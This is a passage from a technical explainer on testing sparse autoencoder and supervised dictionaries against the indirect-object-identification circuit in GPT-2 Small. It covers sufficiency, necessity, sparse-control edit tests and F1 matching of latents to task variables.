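SAE latents come without labels, so they can't immediately be checked against IO, S and Pos. A simpler first check is whether the reconstruction as a whole still contains what the model needs for the task. If a reconstruction of the name-mover outputs has lost the IO name, there is no point in searching its latents for names. Makelov and colleagues use two tests, sufficiency and necessity. Both work on the whole reconstruction and need no attributes, so they apply to SAEs and supervised dictionaries in the same way.

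### Sufficiency

The experimenter runs the model on IOI prompts, reconstructs the activations of every head in a cross-section, and runs the model again with the reconstructions in place of the activations. This discards the error term, so the later layers receive only what the dictionary captured.

Write $L(v)$ for the average logit difference when $v$ takes the place of the activations in the cross-section. $L(a)$ is then the logit difference of the unmodified model, which is about 3.3 here. The score is

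$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L(\hat a)}{L(a)} .$$

If the reconstructions bring the logit difference down from 3.3 to 2.97, sufficiency is 0.90.

A useless dictionary doesn't necessarily score 0. Suppose its reconstruction is always the average activation $\bar a$, whatever the prompt. Its score is then $L(\bar a)/L(a)$. That is 0.09 if mean ablation leaves a logit difference of 0.3, but 0.67 at a site where mean ablation leaves 2.2. When they choose which SAEs to use, Makelov and colleagues therefore rescale the result against mean ablation:

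$$\frac{L(\hat a) - L(\bar a)}{L(a) - L(\bar a)} .$$

On this scale the useless dictionary gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

### Necessity

The second test removes the reconstruction and keeps the error term. Subtracting the reconstruction would also remove the average activation, so the experimenter adds the average back and inserts $\bar a + (a - \hat a)$. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant to the task, the error term has nothing useful in it, and the damage should equal that of mean ablation. The score measures how close it comes:

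$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|\,L(\bar a + a - \hat a) - L(\bar a)\,\big|}{\big|\,L(a) - L(\bar a)\,\big|} .$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 in the unmodified model, 0.3 after mean ablation, and 0.9 when only the error term and the average remain. Then necessity is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.80$. A logit difference of −0.3 instead of 0.9 would give the same score, because the formula uses the absolute difference from the mean-ablation value of 0.3.

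The score is sensitive to small errors when mean ablation has little effect, because the denominator is then small. If ablation only lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 3.1, a discrepancy of 0.1 changes the score by 0.5. This could easily happen when ablating a single name-mover, because the backup heads compensate for much of its loss. This is another reason to intervene on a whole cross-section.

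### Why one test is not enough

If the logit difference depended linearly on the activations, the second test would add nothing. Linearity would give

$$L(\bar a + a - \hat a) - L(\bar a) = L(a) - L(\hat a),$$

and necessity would equal the rescaled sufficiency score whenever $L(\hat a)$ lies between the two reference values. But the rest of the model isn't linear. The signal from the S-inhibition heads, for example, acts through a softmax in the name-movers, where a weak signal may do almost nothing or almost everything.

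If a dictionary captures exactly half of such a signal and leaves the other half in the error term, both tests run the model on half the signal. The scores then depend on how well the model can do the task with that half. The numbers below are invented.

| | No signal | Half the signal | Full signal | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half is almost enough | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
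| Half is almost useless | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The same dictionary would pass only the sufficiency test in the first case and only the necessity test in the second. The example is plausible because shrinkage also leaves part of a signal in the error term.

### The choice of baseline

In a second invented example, an SAE lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 2.4, and only the baseline varies.

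| Baseline | Logit difference after ablation | Share recovered by the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over IOI prompts | 1.5 | 50% |
| Mean over prompts with three different names | 0.3 | 70% |
| Zero | −1.2 | 80% |

The order could be different in a real layer, but the baselines would still measure different things. The IOI average keeps the signal that a name is repeated, so a dictionary that captured only this signal, and nothing about which name is repeated or where, would get no credit against that baseline, though it could get some credit against the average over prompts with three different names.

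Makelov and colleagues prefer the IOI average because it leaves grammar and general meaning intact, which keeps the model close to its normal operation. Zero ablation also removes grammar and general meaning, so an SAE gets credit for restoring them.

### Dictionaries for single heads

Makelov and colleagues ran both tests on all six of their cross-sections, counting the name-mover queries as a separate one, and compared three kinds of dictionary. The SAEs in this comparison are standard ones with a sparsity penalty.

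| | Supervised | Task-trained SAE | Full-distribution SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 labelled IOI prompts | 20,000 IOI prompts | 250 million activations from web text |
| Directions | about 500 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Active at once | 3 | under 25 at almost all sites | 2 to 12 at most sites |
| Recovery against mean ablation | not applicable | over 80% of the logit difference at most sites | 40 to 90% of language-model loss at most sites |
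| Sufficiency and necessity | high | good, but below supervised | poor |

The web text is OpenWebText, an open imitation of the data OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The two recovery figures aren't comparable, because one comes from IOI prompts and the other from general text.

The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests. In the 2024 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues describe the task-trained SAEs as significantly worse than the supervised dictionaries, though not catastrophically bad, and the full-distribution SAEs as notably worse still. In the 2025 version, they describe the task-trained SAEs as good at sufficiency and necessity but still judge that the full-distribution ones fail. They suspect that the gap comes from the training data.

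The task-trained SAEs did well on the sufficiency test partly because they were chosen for being good at this task. For each site, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with four strengths of the sparsity penalty, saved them at various points in training, and selected one that combined few active latents with good recovery of the logit difference. The sufficiency test measures almost the same recovery. It is still harder than the selection, because it replaces a whole group of heads at once and the reconstruction errors can add up. A few of the selected SAEs also approximated their own site poorly.

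The full-distribution SAEs had no such selection. They took more compute to train, so the researchers trained fewer and retrained some where the general scores looked bad. Between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead, meaning active less than once per million activations. At 90%, a dictionary of 8,192 latents has only about 800 live ones. Makelov and colleagues note that they didn't tune any of their SAEs exhaustively and that better ones may be possible. Their result is strong evidence that these dictionaries lost information the task needs, but much weaker evidence about training on general text itself.

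A sufficiency score means little without the number of active latents. In a later set of task-trained SAEs, those with the weakest sparsity penalty recovered close to 100% of the logit difference, but with 20 to 30 latents active on each prompt, while the supervised dictionaries need only three. The strongest penalty reduced the number to three or four.

### Dictionaries for whole layers

Kissane and colleagues tested full-distribution SAEs in every layer of GPT-2 Small. These whole-layer SAEs have 24,576 latents each, except in layers 5 and 7, where they have 49,152. Each was trained overnight on a single GPU, again using OpenWebText, in sequences of 128 tokens.

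The researchers replaced one layer's attention output at a time with its SAE reconstruction and measured the logit difference on IOI prompts. To see how much the task depends on each layer, they also mean-ablated each one, using the average over prompts with three different names. This comparison matters for layer 1, for instance, because it contains none of the circuit's 26 heads, so even a bad reconstruction there might do little harm to the task.

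The splices in layers 1 to 6 left the logit difference roughly unchanged, while those in layers 0, 7 and 8 lowered it noticeably. Splices in the later layers raised it, but this doesn't count as a pass because the model's predictions as a whole had changed a lot.

Kissane and colleagues detected this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical. The logit difference depends on only two tokens, and a model can do worse while the gap between them widens:

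| | "Mary" | "John" | All other tokens | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 2% | 48% | 3.2 |
| With a bad reconstruction | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 4.6 |

In this invented case, the logit difference rises by 1.4 even though the right answer becomes five times less likely. The KL divergence from the original to the altered distribution does reflect the damage, at 0.56 (treating all other tokens as one). Even without an SAE, GPT-2 Small scores the IO name above the S name on about 99% of Makelov and colleagues' test prompts but gives the right answer on only about 91%, because a third word can outrank both names.

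A higher logit difference can also mean that the reconstruction lost something that normally lowers it. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the late SAEs lack latents for the negative name-movers, but they didn't test this.

They then spliced in reconstructions for several layers at once, grouping the layers by the heads they contain. They computed each reconstruction with the earlier splices in place, so the layer 8 SAE's input already contained errors from layer 7.

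| Heads | Layers spliced together | Good enough for circuit analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | No, because of layer 0 |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | Yes |
| Induction | 5, 6 | Yes |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | No |
| Name-mover and negative name-mover | 9, 10, 11 | No |

Kissane and colleagues concluded that they couldn't study a full feature circuit for IOI. The dictionaries work in the middle of the circuit, where the model detects the repeated name, but fail where it uses that information to choose an answer. The researchers therefore mostly analyzed layer 5. Removing the error term in that layer had much less effect than removing the most important latents, which is consistent with the good splice result.

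Full-distribution SAEs fail in one paper and pass in half the layers in the other. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers group the heads. One of Makelov and colleagues' cross-sections combines duplicate-token heads from layers 0 and 3 with induction heads from layers 5 and 6. Kissane and colleagues found a problem in only one of these layers, layer 0, but a single bad layer could make the whole group fail. The remaining cross-sections lie in layers 7 to 11, where Kissane and colleagues' SAEs also fail. The two papers' SAEs also differ in size, training and whether they cover one head or a whole layer, and neither paper separates these effects.

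The passes in layers 1 to 6 show only that the reconstructions are sufficient for the task. Kissane and colleagues didn't remove the reconstructions to see whether the error term alone could do the task. In those layers, a dictionary that captures just enough of a redundant signal would look the same as one that captures all of it.

### Loss recovered is a poor guide

The usual measure of an SAE's quality on general text is the share of the model's loss that it recovers. If $C$ is the average cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next token, then

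$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{C(\hat a) - C(a)}{C(0) - C(a)} .$$

The metric is similar in form to a sufficiency score with zero ablation as the baseline, but it uses general text instead of the task. Kissane and colleagues report it for every layer, so we can check whether it would have predicted the results on IOI.

| Layer | Active latents | Loss recovered | Logit difference on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
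| 0 | 3 | 99% | lower |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | about the same |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | about the same |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | about the same |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | about the same |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | about the same |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | about the same |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | lower |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | lower |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | higher, predictions changed |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | higher, predictions changed |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | higher, predictions changed |

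The average loss recovered does not distinguish the layers that pass from those that fail. The six that pass recover 84.5% of the loss on average, and the six that fail recover 85.8%. If layer 1 is left out because the circuit has no heads there, the two averages differ by no more than a tenth of a point.

Layer 0 is the most striking case because its dictionary damages the task despite being excellent by all three of the usual standards. It has the best reconstruction score and the fewest active latents of all, and Kissane and colleagues could interpret 97% of the 30 latents they sampled from it.

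Averaging is part of the explanation. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a signal that the SAE destroys completely, which raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then rises by only 0.002. If zero ablation raises the average loss by 0.2, the SAE still recovers 99% of the loss. Kissane and colleagues point out that a zero-ablation baseline makes scores from different parts of a model hard to compare, and they advise researchers to also report the raw loss with and without the SAE.

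Recovered loss can be a lenient measure. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, studied a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They took the attention output of a middle layer, after the output matrix, and kept only the directions in which it varies most, without using a dictionary. Keeping 39.1% of the dimensions was enough to recover more than 99% of the loss, relative to zero ablation. The other 60.9% could still matter a great deal for a particular task.

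Makelov and colleagues found that, among their full-distribution SAEs, those with fewer active latents generally did better on the IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on general text. Choosing among these SAEs by loss recovered alone could therefore mean picking worse ones for this circuit.

### Newer attention dictionaries

Both sets of SAEs date from 2024, and training methods have improved since. Attention outputs vary mostly within a subspace whose effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, and randomly initialised latents point partly outside it. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute many dead latents to this mismatch. In SAEs with a million latents, initialising the latents inside the subspace and changing the optimiser reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% and improved reconstruction.

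They evaluate these SAEs by reconstruction error, dead latents and language-model loss. The table for GPT-2 Small gives good reason not to substitute such scores for a test on a circuit. Nobody appears to have repeated the splice-in test with attention dictionaries of this generation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, but its SAEs reconstruct the residual stream. We don't yet know whether a newer attention dictionary would pass in layers 0 and 7 to 11 of GPT-2 Small, though finding out would probably take little compute.

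### What a pass leaves open

These tests assume little, so a failure is informative. Makelov and colleagues regard it as a sign that the dictionary is fundamentally inadequate for the task, whatever its latents mean. An experimenter can still study the latents of a failing layer by keeping the error term in place, but that term may contain the variable of interest.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence about the latents. The formulas contain $a$, $\bar a$ and $\hat a$, but not the individual directions or their strengths, so two dictionaries with the same reconstructions get the same scores even if they split those reconstructions into different latents.

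A dictionary can score perfectly on both tests without explaining anything. For a head with 64 dimensions, such a dictionary could have 128 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each coordinate. Adding them up returns every activation exactly, so the error term is zero and both scores are 1. But the latents are just the original coordinates, with up to 64 of them active at a time. Counting active latents would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't rule out a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos, which would also do very well on both tests. Telling that dictionary apart from a useful one requires changing one variable and checking whether the others stay the same.

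## Testing whether a few latents control a variable

With a supervised dictionary, an experimenter changes Mary to Alice by subtracting one direction and adding another. An SAE has no labelled direction for Mary and may not have one latent that represents the name. Several latents could represent it together, or different latents could represent it in different prompts. The sparse-control test of Makelov and colleagues therefore lets the experimenter change any of the active latents, but only a few of them. The edit succeeds if the model then gives the same answer as it would with the true activations for Alice.

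The number of latents changed must be limited, because replacing the whole activation with another would work with almost any dictionary that reconstructs well.

### The procedure

Suppose the edit should change IO from Mary to Alice in the outputs of the name-mover heads and their backups.

1. Write a counterfactual prompt that has Alice in place of Mary and is otherwise identical.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head in the cross-section.
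3. Pass each head's two outputs through that head's SAE to find the active latents and their strengths.
4. For each head, choose at most $k$ latents to remove from the original activation or add to it.
5. Run the model on the original prompt with the edited activations patched into all the heads together, and note the most likely next token.
6. Do the same with the true activations from the counterfactual prompt, and check whether the next token is the same.

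Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the two tokens agree. The smallest useful limit is $k = 2$, which lets the experimenter remove one latent and add another. A supervised edit likewise removes one direction and adds another, so $k = 2$ gives the fairest comparison. (This $k$ is not the one in "TopK", which is the number of latents active at once.) The limit applies to each head separately, so an edit with $k = 2$ can change up to 22 latents across the eleven name-movers and backups, but the supervised edit also swaps one pair of directions in every head.

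The edited model is compared with the patched model, whether or not the patched model's answer is right. When the true patch changes Pos in the S-inhibition outputs, it directs the name-movers away from "Mary" and towards "John". A good edit should therefore make the model worse at the task on the same prompts as the true patch does.

Some edits score well without doing anything. If the true patch is too weak to change the model's answer, an edit that has no effect agrees with it perfectly. Intervening on whole cross-sections makes this less common, but Makelov and colleagues also report the accuracy of leaving the model alone. In some of the plots in their 2024 preprint, they rescale edit accuracy against this baseline:

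$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the SAE edit} - \text{accuracy with no edit}}{\text{accuracy of the supervised edit} - \text{accuracy with no edit}} .$$

Scores are rescaled so that an edit that does nothing scores 0 and one that matches the supervised dictionary scores 1. For S, the denominator in this rescaling is close to zero at most sites, which makes the rescaled scores mostly noise, so the later comparisons exclude S.

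### Choosing latents by how close they get

The main version of the test ignores what the latents mean. Write $p_s$ for the original prompt, $p_t$ for the counterfactual one, and $f_j(p)$ for the strength of latent $j$ on prompt $p$. The experimenter looks for a set $R$ of latents to remove, all active on $p_s$, and a set $A$ of latents to add, all active on $p_t$, that solve

$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k} \Big\lVert\, a(p_s) - \sum_{j \in R} f_j(p_s)\, d_j + \sum_{j \in A} f_j(p_t)\, d_j - a(p_t) \,\Big\rVert_2 .$$

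The edited activation should come as close as possible to the true counterfactual activation. The experimenter can't introduce a new direction or tune the strengths, which come from the SAE's reconstructions of the two prompts. Methods such as distributed alignment search instead train a subspace for the variable on pairs of prompts.

The changes apply to the activation itself, as in a supervised edit, so the error term stays in place. Makelov and colleagues also tried starting from the reconstruction, but got worse results.

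Finding the best latents is hard in general. If the active directions were all parallel and differed only in strength, hitting the target exactly by removing latents would mean finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist. For $k = 2$, a computer could try every option. If 25 latents are active on each of the two prompts, with no overlap, there are only 1,225 ways to change two of them. But there are about 16 million ways to change six, and the search has to run for every head and every prompt.

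Makelov and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available change at each step, up to the limit. It can miss a set of changes that works only when all of them are made together. The objective also only approximates what the experimenter wants, because it treats a difference that later layers don't use as just as bad as one that changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues call this objective a heuristic and suggest matching the logit difference as an alternative. A low score can therefore come from the search as well as from the SAE.

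If $k$ is large enough to swap every active latent, no search is needed. The edited activation is then

$$a(p_s) - \big(\hat a(p_s) - b_{\text{dec}}\big) + \big(\hat a(p_t) - b_{\text{dec}}\big) = \hat a(p_t) + \varepsilon(p_s),$$

which is the reconstruction for the new prompt plus the error term from the old one. If even this fails to change the answer, the fault isn't in how the SAE divides the activation into latents. Either the reconstruction has lost the variable, or the error term still carries enough of the old value to override the new one. This is the kind of failure that the sufficiency and necessity tests look for.

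### How much an edit overwrites

A limit of two latents is not enough to rule out overwriting, because a single latent may account for most of an activation. Makelov and colleagues measure this with a weight for each active latent:

$$w_j = \frac{(f_j d_j)^\top (\hat a - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat a - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{edit magnitude} = \sum_{j \in R} w_j .$$

The numerator measures how much latent $j$ contributes in the direction of the full reconstruction. The weights of all active latents add up to 1, so the edit magnitude is the share of the reconstruction that the edit removes. It doesn't count what the edit adds, though on average the added latents have about the same weight as the removed ones.

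A latent has a negative weight if it points against the sum of all the latents. Positive and negative weights cancel, so an edit could remove a lot and still have a small magnitude. In practice the negative weights are tiny. In the task-trained SAEs, 31% of the weights are negative, but the negative ones average only −0.002.

Suppose an SAE has three active latents with perpendicular directions for the sentence about Mary and John: IO = Mary with strength 5, S = John with strength 4, and Pos = ABB with strength 3. The squared length of the reconstruction, without the decoder bias, is $25 + 16 + 9 = 50$, so the weights are 50% for Mary, 32% for John and 18% for ABB.

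In the counterfactual prompt, a latent for IO = Alice replaces the one for Mary. It also has strength 5 and is perpendicular to the others. If the two error terms are equal, the original activation is $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$ away from the target. Removing the Mary latent reduces the distance to 5, and adding the Alice latent reduces it to 0. Removing the John latent instead would increase the distance to 8.1, so the greedy algorithm does not remove it. With $k = 2$, the edit reaches the target exactly and removes 50% of the reconstruction.

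Other dictionaries can describe the same activations differently:

| Dictionary | Active latents (strength) | Removed to change Mary to Alice | Edit accuracy | Edit magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per attribute value | Mary (5), John (4), ABB (3) | Mary | 100% | 50% |
| IO name and order combined | Mary in ABB (5.8), John (4) | Mary in ABB | 100% | 68% |
| One latent per prompt type | Mary, John and ABB (7.1) | the only active latent | 100% | 100% |

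The last dictionary has a separate latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos. Swapping one of its latents for another gives exactly the right activation, so accuracy is perfect, and the edit changes no more latents than the supervised edit does. But the swap replaces everything, including John and the word order, which happened to be the same in both prompts, and only the edit magnitude reveals this. No single latent represents Mary as the IO name, because with 216 names, 430 different latents would each cover one of the prompt types in which she has that role.

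The task-trained SAEs have only 1,024 latents each, too few to hold such a dictionary in full. The dictionary in the middle row is a more realistic worry because it needs only 432 latents, one for each combination of 216 IO names and two orders.

A clean edit can have a large magnitude. If Mary's direction makes up half of the activation, the edit has to remove half of it. Makelov and colleagues therefore compare each SAE edit with the supervised edit at the same site. An SAE edit can also remove less than the supervised one, for example if a latent shared by female names stays in place when the edit changes Mary to Alice.

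This comparison works only where an activation carries several variables. The name-mover outputs carry mainly IO, so a clean edit of IO there removes most of what matters and would look much like overwriting the whole activation. The published comparison edits IO only in this cross-section, so its success shows that a few latents carry the name but is weak evidence that they separate it from other variables. The edits of Pos are better evidence of separation, because several of the edited sites also carry S.

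### Choosing latents by what they seem to mean

The search described above uses the target activation to choose latents separately for each prompt, which a person using an SAE couldn't normally do. A good score therefore doesn't show that the same latent represents "Mary" each time. Makelov and colleagues accept this because the test isn't meant to require one latent per name, and because a person might want to control a variable through latents that nobody can interpret.

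In the other version of the test, the experimenter chooses latents by their interpretation. To change Mary to Alice, the experimenter ranks the latents active on the original prompt by how well their activity matches the label IO = Mary (their F1 score) and removes the top $k/2$. The experimenter then ranks the latents active on the counterfactual prompt in the same way for IO = Alice and adds the top $k/2$. Both versions use the same patching and measures, so the difference between their scores shows how much control is lost by relying on interpretations.

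The loss could be large, because a latent that reliably indicates the presence of "Mary" may not be the one that later layers use. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that capture patterns in a model's input from latents that have an understandable effect on its output, and finds that few latents score highly on both. Filtering out latents with little effect on the output improved steering with SAEs by a factor of two to three. Steering a model's output towards a chosen concept is a looser goal than matching a counterfactual prompt, but choosing latents by their inputs alone carries the same risk in both cases.

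For IOI, choosing latents by interpretation does noticeably but only moderately worse than the free search. In the May 2024 preprint, the gap was small, though neither method did very well. After the researchers improved their SAEs, the gap was clearer, but choosing by interpretation still gave results that were far from trivial.

### From "not as successful" to "competitive"

The first results were unfavourable to SAEs. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues tested their standard task-trained SAEs by changing two, four or six latents per head. They could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO, but had to change more latents than with the supervised dictionary. The most successful edits also removed more weight than the supervised ones, though they didn't overwrite everything. For S, the only clear result was that edits failed in the queries of the name-movers. They concluded that SAEs find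 interpretable features but are less successful than supervised features at controlling the model.

About a month later, the same researchers published a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), in which they called their earlier choice of SAEs unfair. They hadn't looked for SAEs that were good for editing. This time they made several changes:

- They improved the training, for example by resetting dead latents in two stages and lowering the learning rate towards the end.
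- They saved each SAE at 14 points in training, which gave 56 candidates per site across the four sparsity penalties.
- They selected the candidate whose edits came closest to the true counterfactual activations.
- They added gated SAEs, and later TopK SAEs.

With these changes, SAE edits almost matched supervised ones at $k = 2$. The researchers didn't test the changes separately, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from better selection. The type of SAE clearly mattered, however, because gated SAEs did much better than standard ones with the same training schedule and range of penalties. Edits with gated SAEs were at least as accurate as the supervised edits, but they removed somewhat more weight.

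TopK SAEs outperformed the gated ones in most comparisons, except when IO was edited with latents chosen by interpretation. They did so under harder conditions, because the researchers fixed the number of active latents at three for every site, to match IO, S and Pos, while the other types could use the best penalty for each site. The researchers used only the SAEs from the end of training, so no type could benefit from a checkpoint that happened to perform well. A workshop paper by Makelov (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, reports the same ranking in more detail and finds that TopK SAEs can almost match the supervised dictionary.

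The version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, includes the new SAEs and the more favourable conclusion.

| SAE | Trained on | Latents changed per head | Compared with the supervised dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from the preprint | IOI prompts | 2, 4 or 6 | worse, and removes more weight |
| Standard | IOI prompts | 2 | markedly worse |
| Gated | IOI prompts | 2 | competitive |
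| TopK, three active latents | IOI prompts | 2 | competitive, and the best of the SAEs |
| Standard | web text | 4 to 32 | much worse, with some failures even at 32 |

The gated and TopK SAEs came closest to the supervised dictionary when the search could choose any latents. Raising $k$ above 2 helped the standard SAEs only marginally, so their problem isn't simply that each variable needs two or three latents instead of one.

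The comparison also gives a reason to select SAEs by something other than reconstruction. Across the 56 candidates at each site, the number of active latents predicted the quality of the edits better than the logit difference recovered did, and fewer active latents went with better edits. This is partly because each latent makes up more of the activation when fewer are active. Swapping one of three equally contributing latents changes a third of the activation, while swapping one of 25 changes only 4%, which may be too little to change a name. The larger share per latent also makes overwriting easier in very sparse SAEs, so their accuracy needs to be read together with the edit magnitude.

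Selecting candidates by their distance to the target doesn't guard against overwriting, because the dictionary with one latent per prompt type would come closest. This selection also requires counterfactual prompts, so although the SAEs learned without labels, the researchers used labels to select among them. This applies less to the TopK SAEs, but three active latents was a good choice only because the supervised dictionary had already shown that three directions were enough. Someone studying an unfamiliar task would have to guess how many active latents to use.

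### The favourable result is about task-trained SAEs

The gated and TopK SAEs that rival the supervised dictionary were trained only on IOI prompts. Little varies in those prompts apart from the names, their order, the place and the object, so an SAE's latents have little else to represent. Researchers who want to find out what a model computes usually train SAEs on general text, because they don't know in advance which tasks matter.

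The standard SAEs trained on general text did much worse. In the preprint, an edit often had to change at least 32 latents per head to have a clear effect, and the weight it removed sometimes approached 1. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs with latent directions frozen at random values. Choosing latents by interpretation didn't help, even when edits could change up to 64 latents.

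A limit of 32 is very generous for these SAEs, because at most sites only 2 to 12 latents are active at once on general text. Unless IOI prompts activate far more, an edit of 32 can swap every active latent in both prompts. The edited activation is then $\hat a(p_t) + \varepsilon(p_s)$, as derived above. Where such an edit still fails, the missing variable is probably in the error term. This fits the same SAEs' poor sufficiency and necessity scores, and it means the control test adds little at those sites.

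The IOI experiments don't include gated or TopK SAEs trained on general text, so the result for standard SAEs may overstate the disadvantage of training on general text. The full comparison takes a lot of work because the cross-sections cover about 50 sites, each of which needs its own SAE. Venhoff and colleagues argue that training and tuning so many SAEs is infeasible for larger models.

### Greater-than

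Makelov and colleagues also tried the control test on two other tasks, this time without first labeling everything the model might use. They edited one or two attributes in a small part of the model.

The first task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 12. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already identified the circuit for this task. The attribute to edit is the two-digit starting year, which Makelov and colleagues restricted to 01 through 20. They edited the outputs of seven heads in layers 5 to 8, including 5.5 and 6.9, which are also induction heads in the IOI circuit. They used standard SAEs trained on prompts from the task.

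Swapping as few as two latents per head gave the same prediction as the true patch 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no intervention. The swap closed about 84% of the gap between no intervention and perfect agreement. The researchers treat the task as a choice between two outcomes, so random guessing would match the true patch about half the time.

This result is better than what standard SAEs achieved on IOI, but the task is also easier. The prompts differ mainly in the starting year and the noun, and an SAE could easily have a latent for each of the 20 years. The result shows that two latents can control the starting year, but Makelov and colleagues report no edit magnitudes here, so it is unclear how much else the edit replaces.

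### Two inductions in one sentence

The other task tests separation more directly and uses an SAE trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues wrote short stories about a child who loves an animal and a sport, each ending with the statement that the child "really loved both". The model can continue by induction with either the animal or the sport. The experimenter tries to change one of these continuations without affecting the other.

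The model has four layers and 33 million parameters, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Makelov and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from 25 names, 6 animals and 9 sports. The model always starts its answer with either the animal or the sport from the story, so its top prediction can't show whether it has the other one right. The researchers therefore score each attribute separately. They count a prompt as correct for the animal if the right animal has a higher logit than the other five, and do the same for the sport. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time for animals and 11% for sports.

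| Intervention | Correct for the animal | Correct for the sport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 85.5% |
| True patch with a different animal | 77.1% (new animal) | at most 1 to 2 points different |
| Supervised edit of the animal | 73% (new animal) | 82.8% |
| SAE edit of 2 to 8 latents | below the supervised edit | nearly unchanged |

The supervised dictionary, again made of averages over labelled prompts, reproduces nearly the whole effect of the true patch. The TopK SAEs have 8,192 or 16,384 latents, with 32 or 64 active at once, and were trained on the same stories as the model. They explain a good share of the variance in the activations. But when two, four, six or eight of their latents were changed to edit either attribute, the edit left the other attribute alone and had a weaker effect than the supervised edit.

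The edits might have been strong enough with more changes. If half of eight changes are removals, an edit removes only four of the 32 or 64 active latents. Makelov and colleagues didn't test more than eight changes, so the result doesn't show whether the SAEs spread each attribute over a dozen latents or leave part of it in the error term.

The result is hard to apply to attention dictionaries because the edits take place in the last layer's residual stream at "both", where an SAE has to represent much more than what a single head or attention layer has written. This is the only experiment in which Makelov and colleagues tested a TopK SAE trained on general text, and it can't show whether such an SAE would allow two-latent edits in attention outputs.

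## Matching latents to the variables of indirect object identification

An edit can succeed even if nobody knows what the edited latents represent. To compare a dictionary with the circuit more closely, researchers have to find out what individual latents respond to and whether this fits the known roles of the heads. Makelov and colleagues scored latents against a list of labelled properties. Kissane and colleagues started from the latents with the largest effect on the model's answer and looked at the text that activates them, which led them to revise the account of the circuit.

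### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 40 out of 8,000 IOI prompts have Mary as the IO name. A latent is active on 50 prompts, and 36 of those are Mary prompts. Its precision is the share of its active prompts that have the property, 36/50 = 0.72. Its recall is the share of prompts with the property on which it is active, 36/40 = 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.72 \cdot 0.90}{0.72 + 0.90} = 0.80 .$$

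The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a latent can't score well by being good at only one of them. For a given F1, the lower value is smallest when the other is 1. Solving $F_1 = 2x/(x+1)$ for $x$ gives the guarantee that precision and recall are both at least

$$\frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} .$$

At an F1 of 0.8, the threshold that Makelov and colleagues use most, precision and recall are each at least 67%. That minimum falls to 43% at an F1 of 0.6.

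A high F1 threshold is particularly important for common properties. A latent that is active on every prompt has a recall of 1 for any property, and its precision is the share of prompts with that property. Half of all prompts are ABB, so this latent would get an F1 of 0.67 for Pos = ABB even though it carries no information about the order of the names. It would pass a threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.8.

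F1 also ignores how strongly a latent is active. If a latent is weakly active on all 8,000 prompts and very strongly active on the 40 Mary prompts, its activation strength identifies those 40 perfectly, but its F1 for Mary is about 0.01. F1 also undervalues latents that are precise but narrow. A latent with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 is informative about the property but has an F1 of about 0.04. If ten latents each covered a different tenth of the ABB prompts and nothing else, together they would identify the order without error, yet each would have an F1 of only 0.18. A low F1 is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary lacks a variable.

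### Which properties count

Every latent perfectly matches the property of being a prompt that activates it. To exclude such trivial matches, Makelov and colleagues allow only properties that people would recognise. For activations at the second "John" and the final "to", these are the order of the names, the IO or S name (alone or combined with its position in the sentence), the gender associated with the S name, and the presence of a particular name, either anywhere in the sentence or in a particular position.

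The keys and values of the name-movers need different labels because the model computes them at the first two names, before the repeat determines which is the IO name and which is the S name. The possible labels there are the current name, its gender, and whether it comes first or second.

A latent can also match a group of names. The researchers rank the names by their individual F1 scores for the latent, then consider the top two as a group, the top three, and so on up to ten. Makelov and colleagues raised the limit to 30 for SAEs trained on general text. Adding names can lower the score, and for many latents the best group had fewer than ten names.

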